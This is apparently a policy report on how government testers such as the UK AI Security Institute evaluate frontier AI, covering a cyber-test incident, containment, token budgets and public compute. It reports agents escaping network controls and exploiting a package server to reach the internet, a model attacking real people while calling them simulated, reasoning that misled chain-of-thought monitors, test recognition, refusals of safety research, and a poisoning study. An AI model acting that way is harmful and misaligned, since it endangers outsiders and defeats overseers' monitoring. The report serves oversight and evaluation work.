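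In August AISI promised to control internet access more tightly, use monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen, and reassess how it designs evaluations. Internet access had been the default in cyber tests, but staff must now justify it each time. AISI also said it would check that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and it began to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

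AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it did the work. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reported that the institute had made the three main changes with the NCSC's support and could resume most evaluation activity. The incident had therefore disrupted these tests for about two months, while developers were releasing new models every few weeks. AISI described the work as a first phase.

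On 23 October AISI published a second investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, into why the model had behaved as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulated form. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

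These findings affect how a tester should build its monitoring. One kind of monitor is a second language model that checks the agent's written reasoning for bad intentions. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this type on its own Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because the agent's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. An institute would be wise to base its alarms on what the agent does and which machines it contacts, and to give little weight to its explanations. AISI (2026) drew a similar conclusion about the environment as a whole, writing that it must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

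Anthropic studied the same runs separately and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but gave different explanations for why newer models did better. The improvement could come from better training or from the newer models being better at noticing a test. A developer has more ways to investigate this. In its September study, Anthropic examined its models' internal activations and past training runs, which an outside tester can't do without the weights and training records.

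An independent review of AISI's own conduct has been slower. In August the institute said it intended to have METR carry one out and that the two were still working out the scope, but AISI's list of posts in late November included no such review. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an independent investigation of OpenAI's incident on 26 August, and by 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an initial eight weeks. METR may be working on the AISI review without having announced it, but a public body that exists to check others should not be the last of the three to publish an outside review of its own conduct.

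### Realistic conditions and containment

Cutting off the internet altogether would have prevented the incident, but it would also have made the test less informative. Real attackers search for information and download tools, so an agent that can't do either may look less dangerous than it is.

A tester can compromise by letting agents reach only approved sites, or only a local store of software. This is roughly what AISI means by fine-grained controls, but even limited access needs monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in which agents had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal server. The agents found flaws in that server and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

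Another option is to simulate everything. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, to test whether Astra would launch unsanctioned attacks. No action reached a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

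This method is safe and well suited to finding out what a model will attempt. It is poor at showing whether an attack would succeed, because a language model simulating a server can only predict how the real one would respond. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise the simulation. In Anthropic's replication of a flawed hacking task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result implied for the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, which is the safer reading because Mythos 5 had also called real people simulated.

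AISI could measure how much containment reduces the realism of its tests. Its logs from before July should already contain results for older models with open internet access. It could rerun those models on the same networks with restricted access and a good local supply of tools. A small drop in scores would suggest that the restrictions reduce realism only slightly.

### Whether developers test more safely

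The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the same summer suggest that developers do not contain their agents much better than governments do. If they did, that would be a serious argument for leaving dangerous tests to developers.

| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | AISI allowed it | They got past OpenAI's controls | A partner's misconfigured environment left it open |
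| Effect on outsiders | Attempts to deceive people and plant code; no resulting harm found | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained limited private data | Agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents |
| Time before the organisation understood the problem | About three days | About eight weeks after the first unintended internet access | About seven months for the oldest incident |

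An OpenAI team had noticed some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. Anthropic found three of its incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth, from January, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

Martin objected to lumping these cases together because the technical failures were different. He thought their common fault was that nobody was monitoring the agents: "You just don't test without monitoring."

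AISI's record looks better than the developers' on both harm and speed of detection, but the comparison is not quite fair to the companies, which run far more tests and so have more chances for something to go wrong. Anthropic's later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, and found no further cases as serious as the four. Developers can also do more to fix the underlying problem. They can retrain a model or quarantine its weights, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of its incident.

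Hiring a contractor doesn't remove the risk either. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached real systems. A government that bought its test environments from a specialist company would still have to check the network was closed itself.

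## How much computation a test needs: the UK institute's experiments with longer runs

Nearly every test of an agent limits the tokens, steps, time or money it can use, and a run that reaches the limit without an answer normally counts as a failure. AISI published two studies in 2026 of how much the limit changes the score. The effect on cyber tasks was large enough to change what a government would conclude about a model.

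### Why a small allowance can hide an ability

An agent breaking into a server spends most of its time on failed attempts. It tries to exploit one flaw, reads the error message and tries another. If the test stops before the agent reaches the flag, the agent scores zero, even if it was one step away.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions, and might have concluded that no model could carry out such an attack.

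Agents use tokens quickly because the model rereads its history at every step. If the history averages 100,000 tokens, the agent uses 50 million tokens in about 500 steps. There is also a limit on how much text a model can process at once, so AISI uses compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of its history with a summary. Without compaction, an agent on a long task could reach that limit before using up its token budget.

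AISI compared how long human experts need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but token use in these examples rises faster than that. The exponent probably describes human time as a function of tokens, in which case a task ten times as long needs about 10 to 27 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones a government most wants to know about.

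### The March study with Irregular

In the first study, AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that older models tended to get stuck early, so a larger budget mostly added cost. The recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow.

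Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI published the rates as curves and used a hypothetical model to show how a small budget can understate what a model can do. The model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the roughly 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens per attempt, and another 5.4 would take 200 million.

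AISI says it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the effect of better models from that of better scaffolds, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

### The larger study of seven benchmarks

The second study covered more subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted each task five times without feedback, and five more times in which it was told whether each answer it submitted was right. The table compares the limits that other testers usually set with those in this study.

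| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain beyond the usual limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
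| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's public summary of this work, published in July, makes the effect on software sound larger. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Both figures can be right, because testers usually allow far more than 1 million tokens on these benchmarks already. The 25% gain is a reason to avoid very small budgets, but it gives little reason to think that the usual software tests miss much.

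Gains on Humanity's Last Exam averaged 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but 8.3 points when it did not. Such feedback is realistic in cyber tests, because a hacker usually knows whether an attack has worked, but someone asking a model an expert question often can't tell whether the answer is right. The study also gave a model credit if any of its answers was correct, even if it later gave a different one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rates on most of the benchmarks.

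McFadyen and colleagues added existing results from AISI's cyber tests, covering ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on "The Last Ones". These tests had limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens, with five attempts per task. Newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded at them more consistently. They also needed fewer output tokens for the capture-the-flag tasks they could solve, but this reduction was less regular across the benchmarks.

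Scores can also depend on whether testers spend the budget on one long attempt or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the full budget into ten attempts raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the same split raised it only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse.

### The measured speed of progress

AISI tracks cyber progress through time horizons, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since substantially exceeded that trend. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time.

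The July study compared that limit with 50 million tokens. With the higher limit, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If a 4.7-month doubling time applied to those models, the steeper trend would shorten it to about 2.9 months.

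The direction of this result is believable, but the exact horizons are unreliable. In May the longest task in the set took an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. The 2-hour figure also looks low, because AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview had solved all six tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million limit.

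If newer models gain more from extra tokens, a low token limit will also make the gap between frontier models and those behind them look smaller. This may partly explain why AISI found open-weight models four or five months behind on short tasks with 2.5 million tokens, but about seven months behind on networks with 100 million. But the networks are a different kind of task, so the limit is unlikely to be the only reason.

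### What a test costs

The price of a test is tokens per attempt × attempts per task × tasks × price per token. A tester could run 71 tasks with five attempts each, as AISI did, on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens of stored text that the service rereads.

If 96% of an agent's tokens are reread history, 3% are new input and 1% are output, a million tokens cost about $0.83 (0.96 × $0.20 + 0.03 × $8 + 0.01 × $40), ignoring a small surcharge for storing the text.

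| | 5-million limit | 50-million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (71 tasks × 5) | 355 | 355 |
| Total tokens | 1.8 billion | 17.8 billion |
| Cost per attempt | $4.16 | $41.60 |
| Total cost | $1,477 | $14,768 |

These totals assume that every attempt uses its whole allowance, but many finish early. AISI's runs with a 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and none reached $60.

Of the terms that determine a test's cost, the token limit varies most. AISI's limits range from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens, a factor of 40, while it usually makes five to ten attempts. Output is 1% of the tokens but almost half the cost. The discount for rereading matters even more, because without it the larger test would cost about $148,000.

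The choice of model can also multiply the cost. Fable 5.2's safeguards route many cyber questions to weaker models, so a real cyber test would need a less restricted version. At the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the same number of tokens would cost about $31,000 on GPT-6 Astra and $62,000 on GPT-6 Cyber.

A well-funded testing body can easily afford one such test. METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, and the $14,768 test would use 0.02% of that. But a full programme that tested 20 models a year on ten sets of tasks this size would cost about $3 million at the Fable price and $12.5 million at the GPT-6 Cyber price. A public office with $10 million a year could barely cover the lower cost, if it economised on staff, and could not cover the higher.

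### Who pays for the tokens

With a closed model, either the tester pays the developer for tokens or the developer provides them for free. AISI's March article gives the cost of its runs but not who paid. CAISI's cost comparisons use list prices, so they don't show who paid either.

The private evaluator METR is more open about its arrangements. It takes donations and says that AI companies have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. Its head, writing as elizabethbarnes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, counted free model access among METR's "conflicting incentives". Some companies provide free access for research even when METR isn't evaluating their models, so a critical report could put that research access at risk as well as the next evaluation.

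A developer that provides free tokens also gains some control over the result. If it grants enough for 5 million tokens per attempt when the tester wanted 50 million, the measured ability will probably be lower, even if nobody interferes with the test. A tester should at least publish the amount it received and say whether it would have used more.

Paying for tokens removes this problem, but it doesn't guarantee access to an unreleased model. In April AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, according to a Financial Times report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access, and Anthropic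 had not explained the decision. A government would be wise to budget for tokens, but it also needs an access agreement that a developer can't easily drop.

### Stopping early with optstop

AISI's optstop tool reduces the number of attempts a test needs. Testers normally fix that number in advance and may keep repeating tasks long after the answer is clear. Optstop plugs into Inspect and recalculates the uncertainty as results arrive.

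Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, sets out the main rule:

stop when θ_U − θ_L < δ

Here θ_U and θ_L are the upper and lower ends of a credible interval, a range that should contain the true success rate with a stated probability. The tester chooses δ, the widest acceptable range. The default probability is 97%, and a δ of 0.05 means an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points either way. The tool applies the rule to repeated attempts at one task and to whole groups of tasks. It can also stop when the range is barely shrinking, even if it is still wider than δ.

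Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, most with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, running every attempt and then working out where the tool would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed no score by more than 2.2 points. With pass-or-fail scoring, it would have skipped 59% to 84%.

These were question-answering and writing tests, and the savings may be much smaller for long cyber tasks. For a model that succeeds half the time, the usual formula for a proportion gives

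n = (2 × 2.17 / 0.05)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1,900

attempts before a 97% range is only 5 points wide. AISI's cyber set has 355. The main rule would therefore be unlikely to stop that test early unless the tester accepted a wider range. Optstop also doesn't shorten an attempt, which is where most of the extra cost of a 50-million limit comes from.

Early stopping can bias a result when success is rare. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and the tester gives up after ten straight failures, the tester will wrongly report no ability about 35% of the time. To guard against this, Optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before applying the rule when the estimated success rate is below 1%, which requires roughly 25 times as many attempts. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so the safeguard never applied there, though Pilditch tested it separately. By default, it would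 also not apply to a model that succeeds 3% of the time at something very dangerous.

Task order can also bias the results. If the easy tasks come first, stopping early makes the model look better than it is. The tool therefore needs tasks in random order, but Inspect does not shuffle them unless the tester asks. The ranges may also be too narrow. In one simulation, ranges meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

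AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests that new users first try its tool, optstop, on a completed evaluation. They can then move to "shadow mode", where the full test runs and optstop only reports what it would have saved, and after that let it stop live tests. For tests of dangerous capabilities, it seems wise to go no further than shadow mode until someone has tested optstop on long agent runs.

### Whether any limit is high enough

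A sceptic could say that even with longer runs, a low score can never show that a model is safe, because someone could always have given it more tokens. AISI thinks performance on its networks would still improve beyond 100 million tokens, and one recent model used up to a billion on MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding software from scratch. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) finds in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the largest useful budget grows over time.

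AISI reports a curve of success rate against token budget. Each point shows the share of attempts that had succeeded within that budget. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is clearly too low. If it has been flat for some time, more tokens would probably add little with that scaffold, although a better scaffold might still raise the score.

McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve as

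g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y is the success rate in percentage points, so g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak when g is below 1. By this standard all ten models were still improving at the end of the capture-the-flag test.

With 355 attempts, just two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to count as continued growth. One adds 0.28 percentage points and gives g = 0.94, while two give g = 1.9. The measure is good for warning that a test may have stopped too soon, but a tester would need many more attempts to know how steeply the curve was still rising.

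A curve also helps a government think about particular attackers. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that cost per success matters most for attackers with little money and many possible targets. At the Fable price used above, AISI's hypothetical model would cost about $33 per success at 2 million tokens. At 50 million, it would cost up to $139 per success but succeed six times as often. A criminal gang might prefer the cheaper setting, while a foreign intelligence service after one valuable target would be willing to pay more for the higher success rate.

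Low limits are still useful. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models AISI tested succeeded so often that it could not calculate their time horizons. CAISI's fixed budgets also make models easier to compare. But the limit has to be reported with the score, and McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources on these benchmarks gave no token limit.

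## Isambard-AI and the UK's public computing

A tester that runs an open-weight model on its own machines needs chip time for long attempts but faces no charge per token. The British government has a good deal of chip time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer run by the University of Bristol. AISI is entitled to use the machine, which makes it much less dependent on developers for some kinds of work but doesn't help it test closed models.

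### The machine

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 "superchips", each combining a graphics processor (GPU) with an ordinary processor. They are grouped into 1,362 nodes of four. The machine cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. In *Isambard-AI* (2024), its builders McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods expected the total cost to pass £300 million over five to six years, mostly because of electricity and staff.

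If every chip ran all year, the machine would supply about 47.7 million GPU hours (5,448 × 8,760). Spread over five to six years, £300 million comes to £1.05 to £1.26 per GPU hour. The real cost is higher because no machine runs at full capacity all the time.

People usually quote Isambard-AI's speed as 21 exaflops, or 21 billion billion operations per second. This is a theoretical peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which is very imprecise but often good enough for AI. Nvidia rates each chip at about 4 million billion of these operations per second, so 5,448 chips come to just under 22 exaflops. But Nvidia also assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because the weights are zero. Few models are built that way, so a more realistic ceiling is about half as high, and chips fall well short of that too when they are waiting for data.

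Scientific simulations mostly use 64-bit arithmetic. Isambard-AI reaches about 200 petaflops at that precision, roughly a hundredth of the headline figure, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The TOP500, the main league table of supercomputers, also uses 64-bit arithmetic. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that Isambard-AI fell from 11th place in November 2025 to 15th a year later.

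### The AI Research Resource

Isambard-AI belongs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national programme that gives researchers and companies free computing time. AIRR's other machine was Dawn, in Cambridge, which had about 1,000 Intel chips. Its replacement, Zenith, uses AMD chips. According to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026), the government spent £36 million to make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful.

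Having two makes of chip could help a tester check a result. Nvidia and AMD chips need partly different low-level software, so if the same weights got the same score on both machines, a fault in that software would be less likely to explain the result.

The government has promised more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times as large by 2030, and plans another supercomputer in Edinburgh. Demand may grow even faster. Salmon reports that the consultancy Technopolis, in a forecast written for the government, expects British demand for AI computing to rise about thirtyfold by 2031, from 33–40 billion GPU hours a year to 1.1 trillion. The starting figure looks high, since it equals almost 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running continuously, but even much slower growth could leave a long queue for public machines.

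### What "priority access" means

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also lists "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the exascale programme, the government's plan for a still larger supercomputer. The £1.5 billion is the total value of programmes that AISI shares with thousands of other users, not money it can spend, and Isambard-AI's £225 million is only 15% of it. AISI doesn't say how many hours of computing time it gets or how its priority works.

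The operator can't settle the question either, because it doesn't choose the users. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Applying for Access* lists three sources of time on Isambard-AI. The business department and the research funder UKRI run public calls, the government's Sovereign AI fund supports start-ups, and the University of Bristol has a small share for its own academics. The page doesn't mention AISI, but workshop slides from April 2024 on the Science and Technology Facilities Council's website (STFC, 2024) list "AI safety institute" alongside the public allocation schemes and the local shares. AISI therefore probably has its own share, arranged inside government. It has also given outside researchers time on the machine, which would be hard to do without a share.

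The public routes would suit a government tester badly:

| Route | Open to | GPU hours per project | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other UK organisations | up to 10,000 | up to 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | up to 20,000 | up to 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Projects in the government's priority areas for science | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

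The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* sets out the limits. The largest route has fixed deadlines. Under the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), applications closed on 17 July and no project could start before 24 August. Applicants review one another's proposals, officials sort these into three tiers, and a partial lottery helps decide who gets time. A 38-day wait is reasonable for a year of protein research, but too long for a test that has to finish before a model's release.

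In the same call, the government reserves the right to pause other users for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". This may be how priority works in an emergency, but there appears to be no public record of the government using this right for an AISI test.

Competition for computing time is strong. In three months, start-ups submitted more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 1.4 years of the entire machine's capacity, and the government responded in June by doubling the start-ups' allowance. Bristol reports that every call so far has been oversubscribed. In an official evaluation, however, London Economics found that capacity had met demand in the early period, though it also saw signs that the machines were beginning to hold users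 back.

Safety research has also become less prominent in the public calls. The government announced Isambard-AI shortly before its 2023 AI safety summit, and the builders described safety and trustworthiness as a priority for the programme. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) was instead for fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. The 2026 call listed AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. This need not affect AISI if it has its own share, but it makes independent safety researchers more reliant on what AISI chooses to pass on.

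AISI's position inside government is less settled than it was. The science department that housed AISI and funded AIRR closed in 2026, and three other departments took over its work, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The business department now helps to run the AIRR calls. A reorganisation like this could easily weaken an informal understanding about priority, so a published minimum number of hours would be more useful to AISI than the present wording.

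In October Nvidia pledged computing worth $50 million a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The computing is for academic laboratories, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The pledge could reduce some of the demand on the public machines, but it leaves British safety research relying on a company that sells chips to many of the developers being studied.

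### Hosting a trillion-parameter model

Whether a model fits on the machine depends first on memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Isambard-AI node has 384 GB of fast memory attached to its four GPUs, so the sums are:

| Nodes | GPUs | Fast memory (GB) | Left after loading the weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 768 | does not fit |
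| 3 | 12 | 1,152 | 152 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,536 | 536 |

Three nodes barely hold the weights. The model also needs memory for its record of the text it has read so far, and an agent with a long history, or many agents at once, would soon fill the remaining 152 GB. Four nodes leave ample room. Each node also has 512 GB of ordinary memory, which is much slower. The builders and the university include it when they quote larger totals of about 850 GB per node.

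Four nodes are 0.3% of the machine. Running them continuously for a year would use about 140,000 GPU hours, a fairly small request for the open access call. At the builders' costs, that comes to £150,000 to £180,000, or about 0.25% of AISI's budget. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need at least eight nodes and would run better on ten.

The model then has to run across several nodes. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Distributed vLLM Inference* describes two common ways to divide it. Tensor parallelism splits every layer between chips, which must constantly exchange results. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers and passes data from one chip to the next. A sensible arrangement is to use tensor parallelism within a node, where the connections are fastest, and pipeline parallelism between nodes.

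Speed shouldn't be a serious obstacle. In the centre's own trial, one node running GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, handled about 35,800 tokens per second, half input and half output. AISI's short cyber tasks could use 17.8 billion tokens at the 50-million-token limit, which one node would process at that speed in just under six days, or about 550 GPU hours. A trillion-parameter model would be slower, and long agent histories would slow it further. But even twenty times as much computing would take 11,000 GPU hours, roughly what a newcomer can get through the Gateway route.

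Testers need reserved nodes rather than a place in the queue, because a model server that stops when its time slot ends will ruin any attempt still in progress. The centre warns that Ray, the program it uses to coordinate several nodes, lets anyone who can connect to it run whatever code they like. After the July incident, AISI would be wise to keep its hacking agents in sandboxes elsewhere and let them exchange only text with the model in Bristol.

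### Chips without weights

All of this assumes that the tester has the model's weights. Isambard-AI has enough memory for a very large model, but neither it nor a much larger machine can run GPT-5.5 or Mythos 5 while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights to themselves.

Access to closed models depends on companies and, increasingly, on Washington. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's way of working is under threat because it relies on developers' goodwill. Meese (2026) reports in *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* that President Trump at one point barred American companies from having their models tested at AISI and relented only in October. AISI's claim on British supercomputers did not change during that time.

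Public chips might help AISI bargain with developers, since it could offer them somewhere to put their model weights. But it would be hard to persuade a developer to put them on Isambard-AI. The machine has had more than 4,000 users, and its builders wrote in 2024 that the software separating them offered only "soft" isolation, with stronger separation still to come. A developer worried about theft would probably want a machine that nobody else could log in to.

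### Is Isambard-AI AISI's main testing machine?

AI Tech Connect, a website for AI developers, says Isambard-AI is AISI's "primary evaluation rig" and argues that AISI's results are credible because it runs its tests there rather than on a developer's computers. It cites *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), but the paper doesn't support the claim.

In the study, AISI examined whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. A separate copy of Sonnet 4.5 ran each test, playing the user and making up the results of the tested model's commands. AISI found no confirmed sabotage, though Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research.

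All these models are closed, so the tested model and the model testing it would both have run on computers that the developers or their cloud partners controlled. Souly and colleagues don't mention Isambard-AI or any other hardware, and the study has no acknowledgements section. The developers' control affected the methods. AISI could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, and in one comparison it had to use the released Opus 4.5 because of "availability issues" with the early version.

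AI Tech Connect also gets details of the study wrong. It names the evaluator as Sonnet 4.6 and describes three experimental factors instead of four. It suggests that AISI got the early Opus 4.5 because the institute now had a supercomputer, but AISI had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, when most of Isambard-AI had not yet been installed.

AISI could have run the software that managed these conversations on Isambard-AI, but that takes very little computing power. The claim may be more accurate for open-weight models, since the Scale layer of AISI's Engineering Playbook covers running the largest of them on a supercomputer. But AISI doesn't appear to have said which computers it used for its published tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

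### What public chips are best for

The clearest records of AISI using Isambard-AI come from research that involved training models, rather than from tests of finished products. The University of Bristol describes two such projects.

One was a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in the text that a model learns from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness, almost regardless of the model's size. Researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. AISI did this work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The university doesn't specify which training runs took place in Bristol, and some may have used Anthropic's own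 chips.

In the other, Geodesic Research worked with AISI to test whether stories about badly behaved AI make models behave worse. The team trained models from scratch on text that included invented news, research articles and fiction about AI. Models trained on text about deceptive AI became more deceptive and more likely to seek power, while stories about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. This effect was strong even when the positive stories made up only 0.1% of the training text.

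Neither experiment would have been possible through a developer's API, because the researchers had to choose the model's training data and train several versions that differed in only one respect. These models were far less capable than frontier models, so the results may not carry over exactly, but a government can use them to decide which dangers to look for in models whose training it can't see.

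Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) is probably the most valuable use of the chips for AISI's security work. AISI could use a few dozen nodes to remove an open-weight model's refusals, train it on hacking tasks and measure how much more dangerous it became. AISI could repeat the experiment whenever a better technique appeared.

Interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, also requires the weights. A researcher could look for an internal signal that appears when a model recognises a test, then suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently.

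Spare nodes could also run open-weight models as graders and transcript readers. Safety researchers still often use closed models for these jobs. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), Geodesic Research thanked AISI for time on Isambard-AI, without which the work would have been impossible. It also thanked OpenAI and Anthropic for free API credits, which it used to write training data and grade the results.

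## The NAIRR pilot and the resources of US government testers

CAISI has no known equivalent of AISI's priority access to Isambard-AI. The closest American equivalent to the British research programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free use of computers, data and models. It mainly serves universities. Companies, including several whose models CAISI tests, supply a good part of its resources.

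### From task force to permanent programme

In a 2020 law, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, to study whether a shared AI resource was feasible. NSF and the White House science office set up a task force in June 2021 with members from government, universities and private organisations. The task force proposed building the resource in phases, according to NSF, and a two-year pilot began in January 2024.

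The pilot has outlasted its two years and is becoming permanent. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reports that in September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. That is $7 million a year for a portal, user support and coordination, so new chips will have to come from other programmes. One is a $100 million scheme for regional computing hubs, initially ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). Another is a $457 million national facility in Texas, which Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, expected to start work in fiscal 2027.

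### How much computing the pilot offered

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's first six computing resources had a combined peak speed equal to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of the same generation. But one machine, Summit, supplied 87.5% of the American total and was due to close that October. The rest were equal to about 625 H100s, and other scientists were already using most of those machines heavily.

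CSET also added up the time set aside for AI projects on named machines and got 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. Its figures imply about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for an H100, which gives

3.2 × 10²⁴ / (7.5 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 1.2 million H100 hours.

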